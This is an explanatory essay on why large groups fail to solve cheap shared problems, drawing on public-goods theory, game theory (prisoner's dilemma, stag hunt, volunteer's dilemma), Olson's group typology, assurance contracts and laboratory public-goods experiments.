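# Why large groups fail to solve shared problems that are cheap to solve, from climate change to AI risk

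## What a collective problem is, and why a low total cost does not solve it

In a collective action problem, each member of a group does better by not contributing to a common purpose, or by waiting for others to contribute, although all of them would be better off if all contributed. Flatmates, fishing fleets, companies and states all run into such problems. The puzzling ones persist for decades even though the members know that the group would gain many times what the solution costs. Antibiotic resistance is one example. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), wrote that countries could stop resistance with technologies they already had but were doing very little about it.

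Most of the theory concerns public goods. A public good benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they contributed to it, and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. Barrett's example is star-gazing. If a town cuts its stray light, everyone sees the meteor shower better, no viewer spoils another's view, and nobody can exclude a household that left its lamps on. That household is free riding, which means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that the term can mislead. If nobody contributes, the good isn't produced, so the group has a free rider problem even though nobody is free riding.

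### The price and the own share

Suppose a group has a thousand members, and each can pay 50 to create 100 of benefit, spread evenly over the whole group. Each payment then gives every member 0.10. If all of them pay, each member spends 50 and receives 100, so everyone is 50 better off.

If one member, deciding alone, pays her 50, she gets back 0.10, her share of the benefit her payment creates. She loses 49.90 by paying, whether none of the other 999 members pay or all of them do.

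If the price falls from 50 to 1, the project returns a hundred times its cost, and each member gains 99 if all pay. But a member still gets back only 0.10 from her own payment, so she loses 0.90 by paying. With *n* members, a price *c* and a benefit *b* from each payment, the group gains whenever *b* is greater than *c*, while the member who pays gains only when *b*/*n* is greater than *c*. At any price between 0.10 and 100, everyone would be better off if all paid, but no one has a selfish reason to pay. With a thousand members, a low price solves the problem by itself only if the benefit is more than a thousand times the cost.

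A lower price does help if people are a little unselfish. At a price of 50, paying makes sense to the member only if she cares about the others' gains about half as much as her own. At a price of 1, caring one percent as much is enough. So a group of mildly public-spirited people might well solve the cheap version of the problem and fail at the expensive one. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia describes a "sucker effect" in which people dislike having others free-ride on them, and may refuse to contribute even when contributing would leave them better off.

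In 1954, the American economist Paul Samuelson published a mathematical theory of public goods, which he defined as goods that one person can consume without leaving less for anyone else. Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, credits Richard Musgrave with the second half of the textbook definition, that nobody can be kept from enjoying the good. Because everyone benefits from the same unit, the group should keep producing the good as long as the sum of what one more unit is worth to each member exceeds the cost of that unit. In the example, that sum is 1,000 times 0.10, or 100, which exceeds the cost of 50.

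It is hard to find out how much each member values the good. A member who expects to be charged in proportion to the value she reports has a reason to say that the good is worth nothing to her. Samuelson concluded that neither markets nor voluntary finance could provide the right amount, and, as Hammond notes, did not say what would. Critics immediately objected that few things governments pay for fit the definition, since roads and hospitals get crowded. Samuelson agreed and called it a polar case, with most real goods falling between it and purely private goods. People can also free ride on goods that don't fit the definition. A health service treats one patient at a time and could turn people away, but taxpayers still have an incentive to evade the taxes that fund it.

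Within a country, the usual remedy is compulsion. With a tax, people decide together whether everyone should pay, instead of each deciding whether to contribute. The member in the example can happily agree to the tax, since she gives up 50 and receives 100. Barrett describes the state as an institution for overcoming exactly this kind of problem. No institution has the same power over states. The United Nations cannot levy taxes, and a treaty binds only the countries that choose to join it.

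### Two games

In the thousand-member example, each member does best by keeping their money, whatever the others do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, by contrast, cooperating is best if enough others cooperate, and not cooperating is best otherwise. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only by working together but can each catch a hare alone.

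In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich (2000) had pairs of students play both games for points. The more points a student earned, the better their chance of winning a dollar. The tables show one player's points; the other player's are the mirror image.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | Partner cooperates | Partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 70 | 10 |
| You do not | 80 | 40 |

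**Stag hunt**

| | Partner cooperates | Partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 70 | 10 |
| You do not | 55 | 55 |

The top rows of the two games are identical. In the prisoner's dilemma, the bottom row beats the top row in both columns, so a player does better by not cooperating, even when certain that the partner will cooperate. Two players who act on this get 40 each when they could have had 70. In the stag hunt, a player who is sure the partner will cooperate should do the same, since 70 beats 55, so the only obstacle is doubt about the partner. With these numbers, cooperating is the better bet only for a player who is more than 75% confident that the partner will cooperate.

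This difference makes a promise to cooperate more credible in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma. A stag hunt player who makes that promise and is believed does best by keeping it. She also gains nothing by lying, because if she plans to hunt hare she gets 55 whatever her partner does. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who plans to defect benefits from being believed, since a partner who trusts her and cooperates raises her payoff from 40 to 80. Every player therefore has a reason to promise cooperation and then defect. Similarly, learning that the others will cooperate is enough reason to cooperate in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma a player who learns this still does better by defecting.

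The students mostly behaved as this reasoning suggests. They played ten rounds of each game, with a new partner each time, and in some sessions one member of each pair could send a non-binding message about the coming move. In the stag hunt, messages raised the share of pairs whose choices matched from 51% to 84%. In the prisoner's dilemma, they raised the rate of cooperation from 22% to 40%. This second increase does not fit the theory, which predicts that such promises have no effect, though most choices were still defections. Showing players what their partner had done in the previous round worked about as well as messages in the prisoner's dilemma and less well in the stag hunt.

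Talk can fail in a stag hunt too. Suppose a hare hunter does better when the other hunter goes after the stag, because that leaves more hares. Then even someone who plans to hunt hares wants the other to expect him to hunt the stag, so his promise to do so is less credible. In experiments, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found that communication moved play towards the better outcome, but that agreements were fragile where each player strictly preferred the other to make a particular choice.

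The size of the group also matters. If a stag hunt needs all of a thousand hunters, and each of the other 999 has an independent 99.9% chance of turning up, the chance that they all do is about 37%. At those odds, a sensible hunter facing the payoffs above would hunt hares instead.

David Hume described both difficulties in 1740. He wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share but a thousand cannot, partly because such a complicated plan is hard to arrange and partly because each "would lay the whole burden on others". The philosopher Brian Skyrms quotes the first half of this passage as an example of the stag hunt, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes all of it as an example of the free rider problem. Both problems are present in Hume's example and in many real cases, which is one reason why people who agree on the facts of a failure can disagree about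 its cause.

Repetition can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) gives an example in which two players have a 60% chance of meeting again after every round. Each player can either always defect, or cooperate until the other defects and then defect in every later round. Two players who use the second strategy expect 7.5 points each over the whole series. A constant defector expects 7 against such a cooperator and 5 against another constant defector. Cooperating is therefore the best reply to a cooperator, which makes the repeated game a stag hunt. The players are no longer tempted to defect against a cooperator, but they still need to trust each other, because a cooperator who meets a constant defector expects only 4 points.

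### Totals, weakest links and best shots

Public goods also differ in how individual efforts combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) pointed out that economists had usually assumed that contributions add up, and described two other rules.

A summation good depends on everyone's total effort. In a town where every house burns wood, for example, clean air depends on the total amount of smoke, not on which chimneys it comes from. Households will usually cut their smoke a little unprompted, because the first reductions take almost no effort or money, but they will stop well short of what would be best for the town. If one household cuts its smoke, the others may even feel free to burn more.

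A weakest-link good depends on the smallest effort anyone makes. When each farmer maintains one stretch of a dyke, the water comes in at the lowest point, and a farmer who neglects his stretch floods his own fields along with everyone else's. His effort can therefore decide his own outcome, unlike that of a single chimney owner. This is often a stag hunt, in which each farmer will do his part if the others do theirs. But if repairs cost a farmer more than a flood would, he will not make them even when all his neighbours have made theirs. Barrett draws the same distinction for countries trying to eradicate a disease.

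A best-shot good depends on the largest single effort. When a house is on fire, one call to the fire brigade serves the whole street and a second adds nothing. *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) counts deflecting an asteroid among the global public goods, and one successful mission would protect everyone.

Hirshleifer concluded that undersupply should be mildest for weakest-link goods and worst for best-shot goods, and *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found that pattern of free riding in the laboratory. Best-shot goods can still be supplied in practice, because they need only one willing party, and a party is willing when its own share of the benefit exceeds the whole cost. Barrett gives the example of the polio vaccine, which was worth more to the United States alone than it cost to develop. The rest of the world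 then used it. No such party exists for diseases confined to poor countries. According to a figure Barrett quotes, 10% of global research funds in 2000 went to the 90% of the disease burden that affects the world's poorest people. Weakest-link goods become harder to supply as the number of links grows, because every party must do its part and a larger group is more likely to include one that doesn't.

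### When somebody loses by the solution

So far every member has stood to gain, but often a few would lose. Suppose a measure would bring 999 members 50 each and cost the remaining one 20,000. The group as a whole would be nearly 30,000 better off. But the loser has a reason to spend up to 20,000 on stopping the measure, while no supporter has a reason to spend more than 50 on getting it through. Supporters would probably spend much less, because the campaign is itself a public good. If it succeeds, all 999 benefit whether or not they helped, so each can free-ride on the others. This is how concentrated interests, large stakes held by a few, can defeat diffuse interests, small stakes held by very many. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that in a democracy tightly organised minorities will tend to prevail over loose majorities. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and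 climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, describes fossil fuel producers in this position, bearing heavy costs from climate action and either passing them on to consumers or lobbying against the policy.

### Three explanations and a rival

A group may fail to solve a problem that is cheap to solve because its members free ride, because they would contribute but cannot count on one another, or because a small, organised group would lose from the solution and blocks it. Free riding calls for penalties or rewards, failed coordination for assurance that others will contribute, and organised opposition for compensating the losers or outvoting them. Each cause also leaves different evidence. Free riders hold back even when they are sure that others will contribute, whereas members who lack assurance join in once enough others have. Organised opposition can stop a measure even within a single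 country, where the state has the power to make everyone contribute.

It can be hard to tell which explanation fits a given case. Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in 2020 that the politics of climate change is a conflict over who wins and who loses, and that researchers had wrongly treated it as free riding. According to Kennard and Schnakenberg's summary of the argument (2023, in *Comment*), if free riding were the problem, countries would match each other's policies and would do nothing without a formal agreement to limit free riding.

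Short-sightedness is a rival to all three explanations, and it does not require a group, since a person living alone can put off mending the roof. If the 100 of benefit in the example arrived only after thirty years, someone who discounts the future at 5% a year would value it today at about 23, and would refuse to pay 50 for it even if she received all of it. If the price were 1, she would pay unless the benefit were more than ninety years away. Ordinary impatience therefore explains the neglect of expensive problems better than the neglect of very cheap ones. It is harder to dismiss when the people who would pay and the people who would benefit belong to different generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that people who are old and rich today pass most of the harm from their emissions on to people who are young or not yet born, and lose little themselves by doing so. On this view,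 climate change is not a collective action problem among individuals, because the present generation would not be better off if all its members cut their emissions.

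## What formal models say about group size and cost

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson gave a general condition for when one member of a group will pay for a shared good alone. Suppose the good costs *C* and is worth *V* to the whole group, and one member receives a fraction *F* of that value. If she buys it, she gains *F* × *V* and pays *C*, so she will buy it without help or promises from the others if *F* is greater than *C*/*V*.

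The less a good costs, the smaller the share of the benefit a member needs before buying it is worthwhile. If the good costs half of what it is worth to the group, only a member with more than half of the benefit will buy it. If it costs 1%, any member with more than 1% will. With equal shares, members of any group of up to 99 meet that 1% condition, but the thousand members in the earlier example, with 0.1% each, do not. When shares are unequal, group size matters little, because even a group of a million can get the good if one member has a 2% share.

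Many goods can be bought in varying amounts, and the condition then applies to each additional unit. Suppose the first unit is worth 100 to the group, the second 90, and so on down to 10 for the tenth, and each unit costs 22. The group would do best with eight units. A member who gets half of the benefit buys six, because the seventh is worth only 20 to her. A member who gets a quarter would buy two if nobody else paid, but buys none once the larger member has bought six. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small. If the price falls to 2, either member would buy all ten units if the other bought none, so here a low enough price also removes the shortfall.

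Olson sorted groups by whether any member passes this test. A privileged group has at least one member who does, and will probably get some of the good without any organisation. In an intermediate group nobody does, but the group is small enough for members to notice when one of them stops contributing. They can then make their contributions depend on each other's, and may or may not get the good. A latent group is so large that one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone else, so nobody reacts to it. Olson expected latent groups to achieve nothing without compulsion or selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether each person has contributed. A professional association, for example, can reserve its journal and legal help for members who pay their dues, and spend part of the dues on lobbying for the whole profession.

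Cheap solutions need only small incentives. In the thousand-member example, a fine of 1 for not paying is enough when the price is 1, but a price of 50 would require a fine of about 50. Somebody still has to set up and enforce the fine, and that work is itself a public good.

### When one volunteer is enough

Even if several members pass Olson's test, the group may go without the good, because each of them would provide it alone if she had to but would rather somebody else did. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann 1985) analyses this situation as a game in which each of *N* members receives a benefit *b* if at least one of them acts, and nothing otherwise. Anyone who acts bears a cost *c*, which is smaller than *b*. The call to the fire brigade is such a case. *Let George Do It* notes of a similar example that if everyone expects someone else to report a hazard, nobody does.

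A member does best to act if nobody else will and to hold back otherwise so, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, no choice is best whatever the others do. When exactly one member acts, the group is in equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only her own choice. The group has *N* such equilibria, one for each member, and identical strangers who cannot talk have no way of picking one. The usual prediction is that they all act with the same probability, set so that acting and holding back are equally good.

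To find that probability, let *q* be the chance that any one member holds back. A member who acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. A member who holds back gets *b* unless the other *N* − 1 members all hold back too, which is *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)) on average. These payoffs are equal when *q*^(*N*−1) = *c*/*b*. The chance that all *N* members hold back is then *q*^*N*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)).

**Chance that nobody acts**

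| Cost as a share of one member's benefit | 2 members | 10 members | 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 46% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 8% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.6% | 1% |

Larger groups are more likely to fail, but the chance of failure never rises above *c*/*b*, the cost of acting divided by the benefit to each member if someone acts. If a member thought the chance that nobody else would act was higher than *c*/*b*, she would do better by acting herself. When acting costs 10% of the benefit, each person acts 90% of the time in a group of two and only about 0.2% of the time in a group of a thousand, but the larger group still has between two and three volunteers on average.

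Diekmann emphasised that this equilibrium is poor. Each member expects *b* − *c*, the same as if everyone volunteered every time, so the group gains nothing from needing only one volunteer. The loss is small when *c* is small relative to *b*. If *c* is a tenth of *b*, each member still expects nine-tenths of the benefit.

The cap only helps when one person would gain more from acting than it costs them. If a good costs 1% of its total value to a thousand equal members, the cost is ten times what any one member would gain, so none passes Olson's test and none will volunteer. The prediction also assumes that members are interchangeable, since a group that can appoint someone to act has no dilemma. Real players do not follow the prediction closely either. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) ran the game once with groups of 3 to about 100 and found that willingness to volunteer did not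 fall steadily with group size.

### When members hide what the good is worth to them

The models so far assume that everyone knows what the others stand to gain. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) considered a project that needs the consent of every member of a group, where each member alone knows what it is worth to her. They proved that, under mild conditions and with independent values, the chance that a worthwhile project goes ahead falls to zero as the group grows. They also gave an example in which this happens even though everyone knows the project is worth its cost.

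For example, suppose half of the members value a project at 1 and half at 9, and it costs 4 per head. In a large group the average value will be very close to 5, so the project is almost certainly worth doing. The members who value it at 1 will not agree to pay more than 1, so the others would have to pay about 7 each. But any of them can say that the project is worth only 1 to her and save 6. Her answer could tip the decision against the project, but in a large group that hardly ever happens. They therefore all understate what the project is worth to them, and the group can raise only about 1 per head.

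If the project cost 0.90 per head, the group could charge everyone 0.90, and everyone would agree. A low cost therefore solves the problem, but only if the cost per head is below the lowest value any member might place on the project, not just below the average. This condition is much harder to meet in a large and varied group, which is likely to include some people who would gain nothing from the project or lose by it.

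The result also depends on nobody outside the group paying part of the cost, and on the total cost growing in proportion to the number of members. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) cites later work by Martin Hellwig, who found that the chance of success can reach one when the cost per head falls as the group grows. Developing a vaccine, for instance, costs the same however many people will use it. A road network for a growing population is closer to the pessimistic case, in which the total cost rises with the size of the group.

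### Staying away from the negotiations

In Mailath and Postlewaite's model, a single refusal stops the project, so nobody can opt out and still enjoy it for free. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, allowed members to do this and assumed that everyone knows how much the project is worth to each member. The Coase theorem holds that people will reach an efficient outcome by bargaining if property rights are clear and making and enforcing agreements costs nothing. Dixit and Olson objected that a voluntary agreement has an earlier stage, in which each person decides alone whether to negotiate. In their model, only those who choose to take part bargain, and they reach an efficient agreement among themselves.

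Suppose a good costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of three identical people, so any two would gain by splitting the cost. If at least two attend a meeting, those present buy the good and share the cost, but all three benefit. When exactly one other person attends, a person gains 25 by attending, because the good is then bought at 75 each. When both others attend, a person loses 50 by attending, because the good would have been bought anyway. If everyone attends with the same probability, the expected gain and loss are equal when that probability is one half, and the chance that at least two people attend is also one half. The chance of success falls to 24% for ten people and about 19% for a very large group.

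Now suppose that the group has a thousand members and the good costs 950, still worth 100 to each. The total benefit is 100,000, more than a hundred times the cost, and ten people could pay for it. In the equilibrium where everyone attends with the same probability, the chance that ten show up is less than one in a billion. The tenth person to arrive would pay 95 for a benefit of 100, a gain of only 5. If ten others were coming anyway, she would get the good for free by staying home, so attending would lose her about 86. Even a very small risk of that loss is enough to keep people at home. But if the good cost only 10, even a very large group would fail less than 3% of the time, because one person could pay for it alone and those who came would share the bill.

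The group also has better equilibria. If exactly ten people come and know that the good depends on each of them, none wants to leave. Dixit and Olson accepted that a fully efficient outcome was possible, but found that even very small transaction costs could prevent it. In the example, a meeting that cost each person 6 to attend would be enough. Ten people would no longer find attending worthwhile, and with eleven, any one of them could stay home and leave the others to pay. Dixit and Olson ended by describing a form of coercion that restores efficiency.

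*Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) discusses two replies to this argument. The first is that nobody can be excluded from the good, which arguably breaks the theorem's requirement of clear property rights. The second is that it is unclear why people who can bargain perfectly cannot agree on one of the efficient equilibria. The paper then gives an example that avoids both objections. Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together, each gains 8. But if one family refuses, the other buys the poor cable and later sells it access for 10. The family that refused then gains 10, more than it would have gained by sharing the good cable, and the family that paid gains 5.

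The total loss in this example is only 1 out of 16, unless both families refuse. The theory's weak point is its assumption that someone can commit to ignoring all offers and that doing so prevents her from making offers of her own. Ellingsen and Paltseva think the first part is reasonable and the second more debatable. In an experiment on Dixit and Olson's game, Hong and Lim (2016) found that groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicted, particularly when they were larger.

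The terms of an agreement also affect who joins it. Wakayama and Yamato (2019), in *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation*, compared an agreement that is ideal for those who take part with a loose arrangement in which participants choose how much to give. In their two-person example, each person is 95% likely to join the ideal agreement and 90% likely to join the loose one. As the group grows, participation falls in both, and the ideal agreement becomes the less likely of the two to attract members, because an agreement that requires more of its members gives outsiders more to enjoy for free. With enough people and a valuable enough good, the loose arrangement can produce more of the good and leave everyone better off.

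### Models in which larger groups do better

Olson concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". The political scientist John Chamberlin challenged this in 1974. He showed that a larger group produces more in total if the good is fully public and each member cuts her own contribution by less than one unit when the others give one more. Each member gives less than in a smaller group, but there are more of them.

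Wakayama and Yamato's example lets us compare this with Olson's claim. Each person has 10 to spend and would put 3 into the public good if she were alone. The table assumes that everyone takes part.

| Group size | Total given voluntarily | Best total for the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 3,000 |

As Chamberlin argued, the total that members contribute voluntarily never falls as the group grows. But it hardly rises after the first few members, while the ideal amount keeps rising. In this model, Olson was right that larger groups fall further short of what would be best for them, but wrong that they are less likely to get anything at all.

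When members have to divide a benefit among themselves, Chamberlin's result no longer holds, and a larger group may do less. But Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, found that larger groups can be more effective even then. In their model, groups compete for a prize, and a group's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. The result depends on how quickly additional effort becomes harder for each member. For example, someone who has already given ten hours this week will usually find the eleventh harder to spare than the first.

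Esteban and Ray quote an example from Vilfredo Pareto, in which a measure costs a thousand people one franc each and brings one person a thousand francs. Pareto expected the one person to win. In Esteban and Ray's model, that person wins ten times out of eleven if the cost of effort rises with effort to the power of 1.5. If the cost rises with the square of effort, the odds are even. If it rises with the cube, the thousand win ten times out of eleven, because each of them makes only a small effort, which costs very little.

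In general, whether a larger group is more likely to win depends on both the cost curve and the kind of prize. Let α be the percentage by which the cost of a little more effort rises when effort goes up by 1%. A larger group is more likely to win if the public part of the benefit, which does not shrink as the group grows, makes up at least 1 − α of what each member receives. If cost is proportional to effort raised to the power 1.5, α is 0.5, so at least half of the benefit has to be public. When α is above 1, size helps whatever the prize is. Even when a larger group is more likely to win, each member ends up with less if they have to split the prize.

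How much this weakens Olson's argument depends on the kind of contest. The model gives everyone the same cost curve, including Pareto's single winner. In practice that winner is often a company, which can hire a second lobbyist at about the same price as the first. Esteban and Ray similarly expected large groups to do well in disputes over issues like welfare payments, where people with little money give their time, and small groups to dominate disputes over tariffs and taxes, where rich participants give money. Their model also leaves out members who would pay for everything alone, so it doesn't cover privileged groups.

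### Thresholds and refunds

Some goods, such as a bridge, are useless unless enough people contribute to complete them. A member of the group may not contribute because she expects others to pay for the good without her, or because she fears that too few will and that her money will be wasted. An assurance contract addresses that fear by having people pledge money that the organiser collects only if enough of them pledge. Many crowdfunding campaigns work this way.

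Suppose a good is worth 100 to every member, and the group gets it if at least 90% of members pay 1 each. The good is then worth more than a hundred times its cost. If identical members decide independently and all pay with the same probability, the best equilibrium gives roughly these chances of success:

| Group size | No refund if too few pay | Refund if too few pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 96% |
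| 10,000 | 78% | 84% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 40% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0.3% |

Without refunds, a member pays only if there is at least a 1% chance that her payment will be decisive. That chance falls with the square root of the group's size, and above about 18,000 members it is always below 1%, so nobody pays. With refunds, paying leaves her worse off only if enough others have signed without her, and the chance of success falls more gradually as the group grows. A low price lets much larger groups succeed, but a group of a million almost never buys even this cheap good.

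Battaglini and Palfrey studied a more general version, in which at least *m* of *n* members must act and each knows only her own cost of acting. They found that as the group grows, success becomes certain if *m* grows more slowly than *n*^(2/3) and impossible if *m* grows faster. Roughly, a member's chance of being decisive is at best proportional to 1/√*m*, so only members whose costs are below some multiple of that will act. About *n*/√*m* members have costs that low, which is enough only if *m* is no larger than about *n*^(2/3). That threshold is 100 for a group of a thousand and 10,000 for a group of a million, but the result concerns rates of growth and does not give an exact limit for any particular group.

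Battaglini and Palfrey also asked what an organisation could add if it had no power to compel anyone. Suppose an event needs three helpers from a group of ten. The event is worth 0.5 to each person in the group, and helping costs each person between 0 and 1. Everyone would agree in advance to draw lots, since a 30% chance of having to help costs at most 0.3 on average, less than the event is worth. But a person whose cost is above 0.5 will not turn up if chosen. Their solution is to ask first who is willing, cancel the event if too few are, and otherwise draw lots among the willing. Each person chosen then knows that the event depends on her. They showed that in large groups this is close to the best that any organisation without coercion can do. The method can work well for groups of thousands, but not for whole countries, which they think need a government that can enforce contributions.

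The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a stronger version in 1998, the dominant assurance contract. If too few people sign, the organiser returns the signers' money and pays each of them a bonus. Suppose all thousand members of a group must sign, the price is 1, and the bonus is 0.50. A member who signs gains 99 if everyone else signs and 0.50 if anyone refuses. Signing is therefore her best choice whatever the others do, which removes both the fear that others will refuse and the temptation to free ride.

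This works only if the contract requires everyone to sign, so one person who dislikes the project or never opens the letter can stop it. If each of a thousand members is 99.9% likely to sign, the contract succeeds 37% of the time, as in the stag hunt. The organiser could require only 900 signatures, but then a member who expects 900 others to sign does better by keeping her money, so signing is no longer best in every case.

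A bonus can still help, but it has to be large. In the group of a million, a bonus of 1, equal to the price, would raise the chance of success from 0.3% to about 56%. If the contract failed, the organiser would owe nearly 900,000 in bonuses, as much as the good costs. A higher price does not solve this in very large groups, because it also makes people less willing to sign. A member whose signature almost never matters will sign only if she expects at least to break even on the contract itself, so somebody else has to pay for the good.

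Assurance contracts also require the organiser to know how much is enough to provide the good. McBride (2009) tested a theory that uncertainty about this threshold raises contributions when the good is valuable enough and lowers them otherwise. The experiment gave the theory only limited support, though participants did contribute more when they thought their own contribution was more likely to be decisive.

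## Laboratory groups that could have avoided a loss cheaply

Most of these models assume that people care only about their own payoff. Economists test this by letting people keep real money or contribute it to a group fund. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put students in groups of four and gave each of them 20 tokens a round. Each student could put any number of tokens into a shared project and keep the rest. The project paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token in it, so each token contributed earned the group 1.6 tokens and cost the contributor 0.6. Each student ended the round with 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything, and with 20 if nobody contributed. A student who kept all her tokens while the other three contributed everything ended with 44.

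Selfish players would contribute nothing from the first round, but real players start out more generous and give less as the game goes on. In twelve experiments of this kind that Fehr and Gächter cite, people first contributed 40% to 60% of their tokens on average. In the final round, 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing and many of the others gave very little.

The usual explanation is conditional cooperation, a willingness to contribute as long as others do or seem likely to. Suppose three members of a group of ten give nothing, and the other seven each give whatever the average member gave in the previous round. If the seven start at 10 tokens, the average is 7, so they give 7 in the second round and 4.9 in the third. By the tenth round they give 0.4, although all seven would have kept giving 10 if the other three had given 10 too. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues think this process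 also explains the decline they saw in groups of up to 100 (*Public good provision by large groups*, 2019).

Reacting to earlier rounds is probably not the whole explanation. In *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) had groups of ten play for 10, 40 or 60 rounds, and contributions fell more slowly in longer games. If people only reacted to what they had already seen, the number of rounds still to come would not matter. Isaac and colleagues suggest that some people give to encourage others, which is more worthwhile when many rounds remain. Only one group played 60 rounds, and its members had a lot of practice, but they still gave 19% of their tokens at the end, down from 51% at the start.

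### Paying to punish free riders

In the basic game, a player who resents a free rider can respond only by giving less, which also hurts the people who contributed. Fehr and Gächter added a second step to each round, in which players saw what each member had given and could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and five points cost 9.

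The 112 students played ten rounds with the option to punish and ten without it. Some stayed in the same group throughout, while others joined a new group every round. In the changing groups, a student who punished someone was unlikely to be grouped with that person in the next round, and would not have known if she was. She therefore paid the full cost of punishing, while most of any benefit went to other people. If all the players were selfish, nobody would punish, so the option would not deter free riders.

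**Average contribution, out of 20 tokens**

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New group every round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group every round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

The students punished free riders heavily, even among strangers. In the groups that stayed together, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two-thirds of her earnings. The threat of punishment alone also raised contributions. When the experimenters began allowing punishment after ten rounds without it, contributions jumped in the next round, before anyone had punished.

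This matters for Olson's selective incentives, which somebody has to pay to enforce. Many of these students did pay, apparently out of anger. But the conditions favoured punishment, because each group had only four people, each could see exactly what the others had given, and nobody learned who had punished her, so she could not retaliate against that person.

### Do larger groups give less?

Olson's prediction that large groups will contribute nothing voluntarily is hard to test because an experimenter can't change group size alone. As a group grows, either each contributor gets back less of what she gives or the group as a whole gets more from it.

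Isaac and colleagues kept the contributor's own return the same as group size changed. A token was worth 1 cent to a student who kept it. If she contributed it, every member received 0.30 cents, whether the group had 4, 10, 40 or 100 members. In other groups, every member received 0.75 cents for each token contributed. Paying such large groups in cash was expensive, so most of the 1,908 students played for up to three points on their course grade. Each of their rounds lasted several days.

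At a return of 0.30, the groups of 40 and 100 gave more than the groups of 4 and 10. At 0.75, size made no clear difference. Three groups of 40 that played for cash gave at least as much as those playing for grades, so the use of grades does not seem to explain the result. *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) had already found that groups of 10 did worse than groups of 4 when the contributor's own return fell as the group grew.

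So large numbers alone do not deter people from contributing. But the larger groups also earned much more from each contribution. At the lower return, a 1-cent contribution earned a group of four 1.2 cents and a group of a hundred 30 cents. At the higher return, a group of a hundred got back 75 times what it put in, yet its members contributed only 30% to 40% of their tokens in the later rounds. Some of the shortfall was due to absence rather than selfishness, since around 40% of members entered no decision in those rounds and the software counted them as giving nothing.

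In the thousand-member example at the start, the total benefit was fixed, so each member's share shrank as the group grew. Testing that case requires comparing groups of different sizes with the same total return. Weimann and colleagues ran experiments that allow this comparison. They linked four German laboratories over the internet, and 5,160 people played for cash in groups of 8 to 100. Each player had €1.20 a round for ten rounds. The table compares groups that earned the same total from each euro contributed.

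| Total return on €1 | Group size | Contributor's own return | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1.20 | 20 | €0.06 | 12.0% |
| €1.20 | 30 | €0.04 | 10.3% |
| €1.20 | 60 | €0.02 | 11.1% |
| €2.00 | 8 | €0.25 | 26.9% |
| €2.00 | 100 | €0.02 | 13.4% |
| €2.40 | 40 | €0.06 | 19.0% |
| €2.40 | 60 | €0.04 | 20.2% |
| €3.60 | 30 | €0.12 | 25.6% |
| €3.60 | 60 | €0.06 | 26.0% |

Groups of 60 gave about as much as groups of 20 or 30, even though each contributor got back only a third or a half as much. The groups of 8 gave twice as much as the groups of 100. Very small groups seem to have an advantage, but growth beyond about 20 members seems to make little difference. The results of Isaac and colleagues mostly fit this pattern. With a total return of 3 for each token, groups of 4 gave more than groups of 10, and with a total return of 30, groups of 40 and 100 gave about the same. The exception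 was a total return of 1.2, with which groups of 4 and 40 both gave little.

In the same table, average contributions in the groups of 60 rose from 11% to 20% to 26% as the total return on each euro rose from €1.20 to €2.40 to €3.60. The cost to the contributor hardly changed, since she lost 98 cents on each euro at the lowest return and 94 at the highest. People therefore seem to respond to how much the group gains, as they would if they were mildly public-spirited. Weimann and colleagues suggest that a higher return makes the benefit of cooperating more obvious, and that once it is obvious a further increase adds little. That would explain why, in the large groups of the 1994 experiments, contributions were no higher with a return of 0.75 than with 0.30.

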